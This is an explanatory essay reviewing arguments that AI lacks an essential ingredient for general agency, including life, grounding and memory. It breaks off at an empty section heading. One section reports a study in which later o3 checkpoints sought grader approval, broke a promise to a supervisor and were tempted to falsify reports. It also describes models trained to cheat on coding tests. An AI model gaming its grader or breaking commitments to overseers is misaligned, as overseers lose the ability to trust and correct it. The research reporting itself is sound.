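# Arguments that AI lacks an essential ingredient for general agency, and how they have fared

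## What it means to say AI lacks an essential ingredient

Since the first electronic computers, critics have argued that machines can never plan, cope with the unfamiliar or pursue goals as people do, because machines lack some particular property. They have disagreed about which property is missing, with candidates including a living body, words that connect to things in the world, internal feedback loops, and the ability to keep learning after training ends. If one of these critics is right, a whole family of AI systems will stop improving at some point, even with more data and computing power.

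The critics deny that AI has general agency, meaning the ability to plan, cope with unfamiliar situations and pursue goals over long stretches in many kinds of environment. The word "general" matters most, because even a thermostat is an agent under some definitions. Russell and Norvig's 1995 AI textbook, for example, counted anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare that definition with six others from computer science and identify four properties that come in degrees: autonomy (how far a system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can change in its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can handle, and generality across domains. They do not require human-like mental states, so on their account a robot can find its way round a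 room and do a complicated job there without having anything like human beliefs about the room.

### The form of the argument

A missing-ingredient argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General agency requires some property X.
2. A certain class of AI systems lacks X.
3. Therefore no system in that class can have general agency.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise and argue either that something else can substitute for X or that the systems do have X.

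The premise that general agency requires a particular ingredient has been proved for one ingredient, a world model, which is an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves this for a simplified setting in which the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An agent counts as general if it comes close enough to the best possible performance (a "regret bound") across a large and varied set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a desired state. The proof recovers a predictive model of the environment from the agent's goals and choices, so any agent that general must have learned one.

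The theorem supports a critic less than it seems to, because it implies that any system that does well enough on those goals has a world model, whether or not its designers set out to build one. Likewise, if X is necessary, good performance is evidence that X is present. A critic therefore needs an independent reason to think that the systems lack X, and that reason must remain convincing given the systems' successes.

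### Turing's replies in 1950

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* answered arguments of this kind as early as 1950. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected several objections, including "arguments from various disabilities", whose proponents grant that machines can do many things but say that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

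Turing noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims. He thought they had seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He traced many of the limits to small storage. Until recently, even a thousand digits of storage had been very rare, and a machine with so little could hardly behave in varied ways. The Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 binary digits. He expected that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes.

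The diagnosis explains why people believed such claims but doesn't show that any of them was false, since AI may still lack X even if the claim that it does is badly supported. Turing admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

Turing spent longer on an objection by Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. Lovelace held that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. (Turing notes in a footnote that the "only" is a later gloss.) Turing replied that Lovelace had no evidence that such machines could originate anything, which is different from having evidence that they could not. The engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that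 originates things, if such a machine exists. He added that machines often surprised him, and that people who think machines cannot do this wrongly assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

Turing's most important reply was to propose that engineers could program something like a child's mind and teach it, instead of programming an adult mind. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. Turing thought these signals alone carried too little information to teach much, so the teacher would also need a separate channel for instructions. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine does only what someone knows how to order it to do. Turing had tried this method on one small machine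 and did not consider the experiment a success.

### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the present dispute concerns language models, which developers build in a way that partly resembles Turing's proposal. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength or "weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a stage called pre-training, in which developers run enormous quantities of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers and uses an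 "attention" mechanism to identify which parts of the input matter most for interpreting the rest.

The resulting base model continues text and does little else reliably. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes the scores come from people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so scoring takes little effort.

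A base model that answers at once makes only one pass through its layers for each piece of text. Chain of thought relaxes that limit by having the model write out intermediate steps and read them back, so later steps can build on earlier ones. The safety report describes a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a strained justification. A reasoning model wrote down three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans and a candle), compared them with the clues and chose coffee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places the main advance between 2024 and 2026, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning can produce such reasoning, including backtracking and self-checking, without anyone scripting it.

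An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next action. Developers call this software scaffolding, and it often includes a place for the model to keep notes.

### "Cannot": in principle or in practice

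Someone who says that AI cannot plan because it has no memory is claiming that memory is essential to planning and that AI lacks it. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "cannot", "AI" and "plan".

Saying that AI "cannot" do something may mean that it is strictly impossible or only that it is very hard. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish objections to machine consciousness this way in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, and the distinction applies equally well to objections about capability. Memory, for example, is necessary in principle for some tasks. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a deterministic language model with inputs of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, so it cannot carry out every computation. But this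 limit matters only for tasks of unlimited size. Every physical computer also has finite memory, as does the brain, whose capacity Turing's contemporaries estimated at between ten billion and a million billion binary digits.

For planning a week's work, then, the useful question is how much memory helps. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports a comparison from MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later tasks depend on what happened in earlier sessions. Agents with an active memory completed over 80 per cent of the tasks, while agents with only a long input completed roughly 45 per cent. Active memory therefore made a large practical difference, but lacking it did not make this kind of work impossible.

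Some critics argue that artificial general intelligence is strictly impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that it is out of reach for any computer, "not merely distant or difficult". They reason that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence, a living person in a natural and social world. Formally, they argue that such systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that you cannot use averages to predict what will happen along a single history. In an example they borrow from economics, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chance. The average across many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because $\frac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05$. Yet the typical player's wealth changes each round by a factor of $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx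 0.949$, and nearly everyone who keeps playing is ruined. Machine learning depends on the future statistically resembling the training data, and they argue that in a non-ergodic world it will not.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. If the world departs from the training data, good past performance does not guarantee good future performance, but failure is not certain either. People also face a changing world with only past experience to go on. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could run a model of the brain if somebody had one, but they object that nobody can write down the equations and starting state for roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but it applies to building an agent only if an agent has to be such a copy. Their evidence that it does is that intoxication and neurological disease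 impair thought, which shows how one working design breaks down but does not rule out other designs.

### "AI": which systems lack the ingredient

"AI" may refer to all computers, all neural networks, bare language models, or models that run with tools and memory. Even "LLM" (large language model) is ambiguous. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro counts at least five things writers mean by it, from the base model to a commercial product containing several models.

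Whether the memory claim is true depends on which of these systems it describes. It is plainly false of computers in general, because a store is one of the three parts that Turing listed in describing a digital computer. It is also false of neural networks as a class, since by 2015, Du notes, researchers had built networks that read from and write to an external memory. It is half true of a bare language model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates short-term memory, the workspace within a session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. A bare model has the workspace, since it can read whatever text is in its input (its "context window"), but it carries nothing over to the next session. Du imagines a debugging assistant of this kind that on Monday retries a fix that crashed the program on Friday.

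An agent with stored notes avoids that problem, though not completely. When software repeatedly summarises an agent's history to save space, rare details drop out, and an instruction such as never to touch the live database directly may be gone by the third summary. Agents' long-term memory is therefore unreliable, which supports a much more modest conclusion than that they lack an essential ingredient.

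Schuurmans's main result shows that whether an AI system lacks an ingredient can depend on what one counts as part of the system. He took an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and left its weights unchanged, but added a simple dictionary for storage and a short program that copied text between the dictionary and the model. The combination can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a language model can do the same unaided if its chain of thought may grow without limit. These results rule out inferring the limits of everything one can build with a model from the limits of a single pass through it. They don't show that a model will plan well, since a person had to work out the instructions.

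Campero and colleagues mention well-known criticisms of current methods by Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, all of whom have argued that particular algorithms lack something crucial. Their arguments can be read as evidence that every digital approach will hit similar limits, or equally as advice to try a different program, such as one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols. On the second reading, the missing ingredient is something for researchers to work on.

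### "Plan": what a system can do and what it really is

A critic may accept that an agent breaks a goal into steps, orders them and revises them when one fails, but still deny that it plans. They may also say that looking up saved notes is not remembering. These claims are no longer about performance, so no success by the agent will count against them.

Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, traces the split to two ways of studying agency. Researchers who take an architectural approach examine whether a system has the right kind of internal mechanism, as a physiologist would. Those who take a behavioural approach consider whether observers need to treat the system as an agent to make sense of what it does. Wong finds that the first group tends to take human or animal design as the standard and exclude other designs without argument. He finds that the second group attributes agency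 too freely, as viewers did in 1940s psychology research when they saw purposes in moving geometric shapes. He concludes that judging whether a system is an agent requires both kinds of evidence.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi judges language models by their internal workings and holds that they have "agency without intelligence". In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi's premises are that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the formal structure of text. Gilestro, who proposes tests for claims that no evidence could overturn, objects that if both premises are accepted, nothing a model does can affect the conclusion. The objection is fair with respect to capability, because Floridi accepts that a model's text is often indistinguishable from a person's, and his thesis therefore gives forecasters no reason to expect worse text. Turing had noticed a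 similar problem with disability arguments, which claim that a machine could never do X. He thought many of them were disguised arguments about consciousness, and that describing a method by which a machine could do X rarely impressed anyone, because the method had to be mechanical and so seemed "rather base".

A claim about what a system is can still matter to a forecast if someone uses it to predict a task at which the system will fail. Landgrebe and Smith do this when they predict that machines will not cope with open-ended environments. They accept that test results bear on this prediction, but argue that the tests are unsound. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems, and signs that several companies' models had seen some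 of the solutions in training. Prior exposure to the answers inflates a score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers it. Exposure also cannot explain success on a problem that nobody had solved when the model's training ended.

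## The argument that only living things have goals

Some biologists and philosophers think the missing ingredient is life. They say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a goal nobody gave it, which is to stay alive, while a computer program has only the goals of the people who build or use it. On this view, if general agency requires goals of one's own, no program will ever have it.

### How a cell makes itself

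The argument starts from autopoiesis, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined in the early 1970s for the way a living system continually produces and maintains its own parts. Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how this works in a single cell:

1. Metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and nucleic acids such as DNA.
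2. The new proteins fold into working shapes, and molecules assemble into larger structures such as membranes. This goes right only in a fluid with the right chemistry.
3. The cell keeps its fluid that way by controlling what crosses its outer membrane.
4. The membrane and the transporters in it consist of fats and proteins, which come from step 1.

Jaeger puts the same point more generally in terms of constraints. A constraint is anything that narrows what a physical process can do, as an enzyme does when it steers a chemical reaction. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build the candle. A cell uses energy from food to build constraints, and these direct more energy into building further constraints. When every constraint in a system depends on another one there and also helps to produce one, the system has "organisational closure". (It still has to take in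 food and get rid of waste, so it is closed only in this one respect.)

A cell falls apart unless it keeps working, so some things are good or bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. Jaeger concludes that staying alive is an organism's primary goal, which it can have without a mind or intention. He holds that living things obey ordinary physics and differ from other matter only in their organisation, so his argument does not appeal to vitalism, the idea of a special life force.

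### Jaeger's objection to the term "AI agent"

Jaeger finds nothing comparable in an algorithm. People supply its instructions, data and objective, and the computer it runs on. It does no work to stay in existence, and someone can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance. He grants that a program may choose between tasks without direction, but he thinks it still does so on behalf of whoever set it up. He therefore calls "AI agent" a "gross misnomer" and prefers "algorithm".

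More data and larger networks would not change his mind, because he thinks they add the wrong kind of complexity. A large neural network is computationally complex, which means roughly that nobody can work out what it will do without running it. But its instructions and hardware stay fixed while it runs, whereas a cell rebuilds its own machinery as it operates, including the enzymes that read its DNA.

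Jaeger concedes that algorithms already outdo people at many well-defined tasks, such as chess, Go, complicated scheduling and intricate mathematical proofs. He also accepts that programs can emulate autopoiesis to some extent. John von Neumann showed that self-producing patterns can arise in cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change state by simple rules. Later researchers wrote programs that redefine their own rules. But Jaeger doubts that any such simulation could be complete, and he objects that a program, unlike a cell, doesn't build its own hardware. If anyone does create artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

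### Finding new uses for things

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) go further than the arguments above and predict that AI will fail at a specific task: finding new uses for objects. They call such uses "affordances", a psychologist's term for the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present to it. They argue that because nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, no algorithm can deal with them, and only organisms can discover new ones.

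Kauffman's *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) describes some engineers who were building a tractor. They mounted a huge engine block on a chassis, and the chassis broke. Then one of them realised that the block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis. Kauffman argues that the uses of something like an engine block or a screwdriver are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can find them all or, in general, find a new one.

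The last step is a mistake. No algorithm can list all the truths of arithmetic without also listing some falsehoods, but programs still prove new theorems. To find one new use for a screwdriver, a program needs a way to propose candidates and check them. It doesn't need a complete list of uses, which people don't have either.

The weaker claim that AI is bad at finding unusual uses for objects has better support. For *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) compiled a database of more than 4,000 entities, with their parts, physical properties and over 150,000 possible uses. They used it to generate 14,000 tasks that call for unusual uses, such as opening a sealed box with the hard, sharp tip of a key. The ten models they tested often chose a plausible object, but performance dropped by over 60 per cent when the models also had to identify the right part and property. The gains from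 using larger models soon levelled off, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little.

That is a real weakness, at least in those models, which included the GPT-5 family and are no longer the strongest. But it is far from proof that only organisms can do the task. A language model even helped compile the database of uses. Because the answers come from a fixed database, the benchmark can't test the case that interests Kauffman most, a use nobody has thought of.

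Roli and colleagues also say that mathematical discovery depends on insight, and that insight is not algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling round a dark room until he found the light switch. This claim is hard to reconcile with Jaeger's later concession about intricate proofs, though he may have meant only long, routine ones. If a machine finds a proof that a person could have found only through insight, then either the machine had the insight or the proof could be found without it, and in both cases the supposed limit did not stop the machine from finding the proof.

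### Does it follow that AI will not surpass people?

Jaeger also predicts that algorithms "will not surpass us in general intelligence, whatever that may mean". A reader could accept this prediction without accepting his claim that algorithms are not agents, and vice versa.

Jaeger can get from his claim about goals to his prediction about AI through his definition of general intelligence, which has seven features, including reasoning, learning, common sense and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". If only organisms set their own goals, algorithms lack general intelligence in this sense and cannot surpass people in it. But a machine that designed vaccines and ran companies better than anyone would also lack it if it did so because somebody had asked. Read this way, the prediction would hold however capable machines became, so it is useless to a forecaster. A bacterium has goals of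 its own in Jaeger's sense but can do neither job, so having such goals is not enough for ability. Showing that they are necessary would take a separate argument.

Jaeger bases his argument on a distinction between "small" and "large" worlds that he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, since its rules define every possible problem. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. He thinks calculation cannot work out what the problem is. To search for the relevant facts, a program must first determine where to search, which is another question about relevance, and so on without end. Jaeger thinks an organism escapes this regress because some things matter to it, whereas an algorithm has no basis for picking out what is relevant because nothing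 matters to it.

If Jaeger were right about this, it would limit what AI can do at work and in daily life, where few problems are well defined from the start. But his own example, a bacterium, distinguishes food from poison using mechanisms that evolved because ancestors with the right responses survived. Training also strengthens responses that succeed, so it could teach a network to pick out what is relevant even if the network has nothing at stake. Jaeger can reply that people chose the training objective. That bears on whose goal it is, but he gives no good reason to think that a system is worse at picking out what is relevant when its goal comes from someone else.

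His argument has also fared badly on specifics. He says that algorithms cannot deal with common sense or ambiguity, and that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros share much of his view of life, but their *Transforming Agency* (2024) reports that language models have passed common-sense tests designed to be especially hard for them, and can explain jokes.

Fragility might still matter indirectly. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that an organism's own parts keep changing, so it must constantly adjust to keep them working together, and that this pressure and pressure from the environment both drive intelligence upward. This may well help explain why animals are so adaptable. It gives engineers a reason to train AI under changing conditions, but doesn't show that a system has to be alive to benefit from them.

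### Middle positions

Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are agents, but they break the question into parts. They use three conditions that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** its own activity determines what counts as success or failure for it.
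- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with the world, and doesn't just get pushed around by it.

The bacterium meets all three conditions. In their view, a language model fails the first because people and machines maintain it from outside, and the second because its goals come from an external training objective. They think it can partly meet the third. A bare model only responds to prompts, but one that reads back its own output and has memory, plans and tools steers itself to some extent.

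Some of their evidence is out of date. They cited as evidence that models never detect their own mistakes unless someone prompts them, but reasoning models now backtrack and check their work unprompted. This does not answer the objection about where the goals come from, since a model can learn to check its work against a standard that somebody else set.

Barandiaran and Almendros allow that agency can come from something other than metabolism. A person's habits also support one another and make up an identity, and someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher has goals that go well beyond survival. They accept that a digital system may one day sustain itself in a comparable way, but for now they describe language models as "intelligence without agency", reversing Floridi's phrase. They also ask whether a system can complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. They don't answer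 that question, so their account sets no firm limit on what AI can do.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) set a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They argue that an agent's actions and goals depend on its history, the range of things it can do and its environment, and in turn change all three. In their view, the first goals can come from a designer or "mother nature", but an agent must develop further goals while pursuing them. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from others to crack things open with a stone, then starts cracking every new object it finds.

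Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this test to two systems from 2023. In the first, researchers placed characters run by a language model in a simulated town, where each character stored its experiences, reflected on them and planned its day. One character, told to organise a Valentine's party, invited nine others, three of whom passed on the invitation, and those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters count as agents inside the simulation. The second system, Coscientist, could look things up, write code and run real chemistry equipment, but it kept no history from one experiment to the next. They make a fairly modest engineering proposal, which is to combine the first system's memory with the second's access to the world and let the result acquire new tools.

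The two thresholds classify simple cases in opposite ways. Barandiaran and Almendros treat the bacterium as a prime example of an agent, but they don't count the party guests as agents. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count the party guests but exclude single-celled organisms, which react according to their kind and not according to what each has learned. Their threshold is the better one for predicting who could organise a party.

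### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Functionalists go further and treat origins as irrelevant. They define mental properties by what a system does with its inputs and internal states, whatever it is made of. On this view, a system has a goal if it keeps working towards some result, changes its methods when circumstances change and recovers from setbacks. Roli and colleagues mention a related view held by Daniel McShea, who explains goal-seeking in terms of feedback.

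Barandiaran and Almendros think functionalist accounts are too liberal, because not everything a system does is an action. Someone blown into a bicycle by the wind has not acted, as they would have by reaching for it. The worry is fair, and observers do see purposes where there are none. A functionalist can answer it with a stricter test, which is to change what the system believes about how to get the result, while leaving the task alone, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Wind would fail this test because it has no beliefs to change. The test is also the right one for forecasting, since someone who knows a system's goal can predict what it will do in untried situations.

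### Reward-seeking in o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's o3 to find out whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks its approval acts exactly like one that aims to do what the developers intend.

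So the researchers set the two against each other. They made two copies of a saved version of the model and trained each further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned, for example, that the grader favoured single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership favoured double ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

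They then compared how often each copy used the style. Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which single quotation marks prevail in the copy that believes the grader wants them, and $q$ the same share in the copy that believes the developers want them. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithm matters because a style the model already uses almost always or almost never has little room to change in percentage points.

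Højmark and colleagues did this for four versions of o3, saved at successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They used three coding styles and 14 sets of coding tasks, and set the grader against the developers, users and a fictional EU law. On average, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the researchers left the grader out and set, for example, users against developers, the gap changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later versions had just become more responsive to any authority they read about.

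A test of honesty gave the most striking result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task. This time the documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
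|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87 per cent is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents. But teaching it that the grader valued honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises, even though it had also learned that its developers didn't mind. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

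The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a user, a grader or the leadership. It mostly identified the right aim, though it did poorly on the user-pleasing model. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference, measured on a single coding style, rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and on some of those tasks the trend was weak.

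Still, this is good evidence that training can instil something like a goal. The late version adjusted its behaviour to whatever it predicted would earn approval, on matters as different as quotation marks and honesty, and nobody had told it to put the grader above its developers. Jaeger holds that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent", but it is hard to say on whose behalf o3 acted when it broke its promise, since it had read that its developers wanted honesty.

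Jaeger could answer that the goal was still not the model's own. People built the grader, and the model's existence didn't depend on scoring well, so the model wasn't keeping itself alive as a cell does. Højmark and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their method can't tell whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and it doesn't test whether a model forms new goals over months of activity, as a monkey does. The experiment therefore doesn't undermine Jaeger's position on autopoiesis.

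Jaeger infers from AI's lack of natural agency that an autonomous AI working against human intentions is "extremely unlikely". That inference has not held up. The o3 results show that a model that was neither alive nor maintaining itself learned to act against what it believed its developers wanted, as a side effect of training to make it more capable.

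## The argument that text alone cannot give a system meaning

An AI agent does most of its work in language. Some critics think its words mean nothing to it because it learned them only from other words. They say it lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. The argument has three well-known versions, which differ on whether a system without grounding would ever make a mistake that revealed the lack.

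### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, although the story never mentions it. Searle wanted to refute "strong AI", his name for the claim that a program like this literally understands the story.

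John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those he receives, based only on their shapes. The people outside call the incoming symbols stories and questions, and the outgoing ones answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word. He concludes that a computer following the same rules doesn't understand either, because it has nothing he lacks.

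One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Another reply is that a computer could understand if it were put in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle thinks this adds nothing, because the camera would only send more symbols into the room.

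Philosophers still argue about these replies, but forecasters don't need to settle the debate. Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect, and he says he has no objection to AI as a tool. His argument, like Floridi's thesis, therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to produce worse plans or computer programs than a person would.

### The Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols that need defining. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Harnad's target is narrower than Searle's. Searle objects to every kind of program, including neural networks, whereas Harnad objects to systems that only manipulate symbols by explicit rules and proposes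 neural networks as part of the solution.

In Harnad's proposal, a network learns from sensory input which features distinguish horses from everything else, and connects those features to the name "horse". It does the same for stripes. The system can then learn the word "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and recognise the first zebra it meets. Most words could get their meaning from descriptions like this. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) looks for a core of dictionary words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions alone. Only the words in that core would need a direct link to the world.

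Harnad's version does predict a failure, because his test for grounding is partly behavioural. The system must be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its words refer to. A program that takes in only text can't pick out a horse in a field, but we can infer little from that about what it can do with text. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, so his theory had evidently not led him to expect how much a program could do with text alone. He still denies that ChatGPT understands, and says the full test requires a robot that can match a person in both conversation and physical activity. He suspects that regularities in language itself, which emerge only in enormous quantities of text, help to explain ChatGPT's performance.

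### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the boldest prediction of the three. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A language model's training data contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that the model cannot learn the relation between the two.

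They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict one person's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It manages small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus does not know what she is talking about and cannot help.

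Searle assumes that the system's answers are indistinguishable from a fluent speaker's, but Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. GPT-2 also completed the phrase "Three plus five equals" incorrectly every time, and they argued that no pure language model could do such sums.

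That last prediction failed almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out the same year and learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when its prompt included a few worked examples. Current models also give sensible advice about bears. An obvious explanation is that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides and arithmetic books.

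Bender and Koller had anticipated and rejected this explanation. They argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep thinking of new things to say, and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But instead of memorising, a system that lacks meaning in their sense might infer from the text how the situation the text is about is structured, and use that to produce replies it has never seen.

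They deserve credit for naming tasks in advance, which is what Gilestro asks of sceptics. They are less firm about what success at translation would show. They write that if models trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on paired examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

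### A board learned from lists of moves

Researchers can test whether prediction can teach a model about the situation behind a text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did so with Othello, a board game in which players place black or white discs and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves, using a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board.

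After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained model. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, although it had seen none of the test games.

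They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, a second, smaller network. The probe took in the numbers passing through the first network and was trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for a probe on an untrained model.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model represents the board internally. The probe might read the list of moves from the model's internal state, learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board itself. Or the model's internal state might contain information about the board that the model doesn't use.

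So Li and colleagues took a position partway through a game, chose one square and adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output for that square changed. They left the list of moves in the input unchanged. If the model was using its internal board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. It nearly always did. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

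Later research strengthened the finding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. Read that way, the model's representation of the board is linear and much easier to find and edit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests larger language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, using a method designed to avoid the weaknesses of probes. It reports more direct evidence for the same conclusion.

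These experiments refute the general claim that a system trained to predict symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and 20 million games cover it well.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

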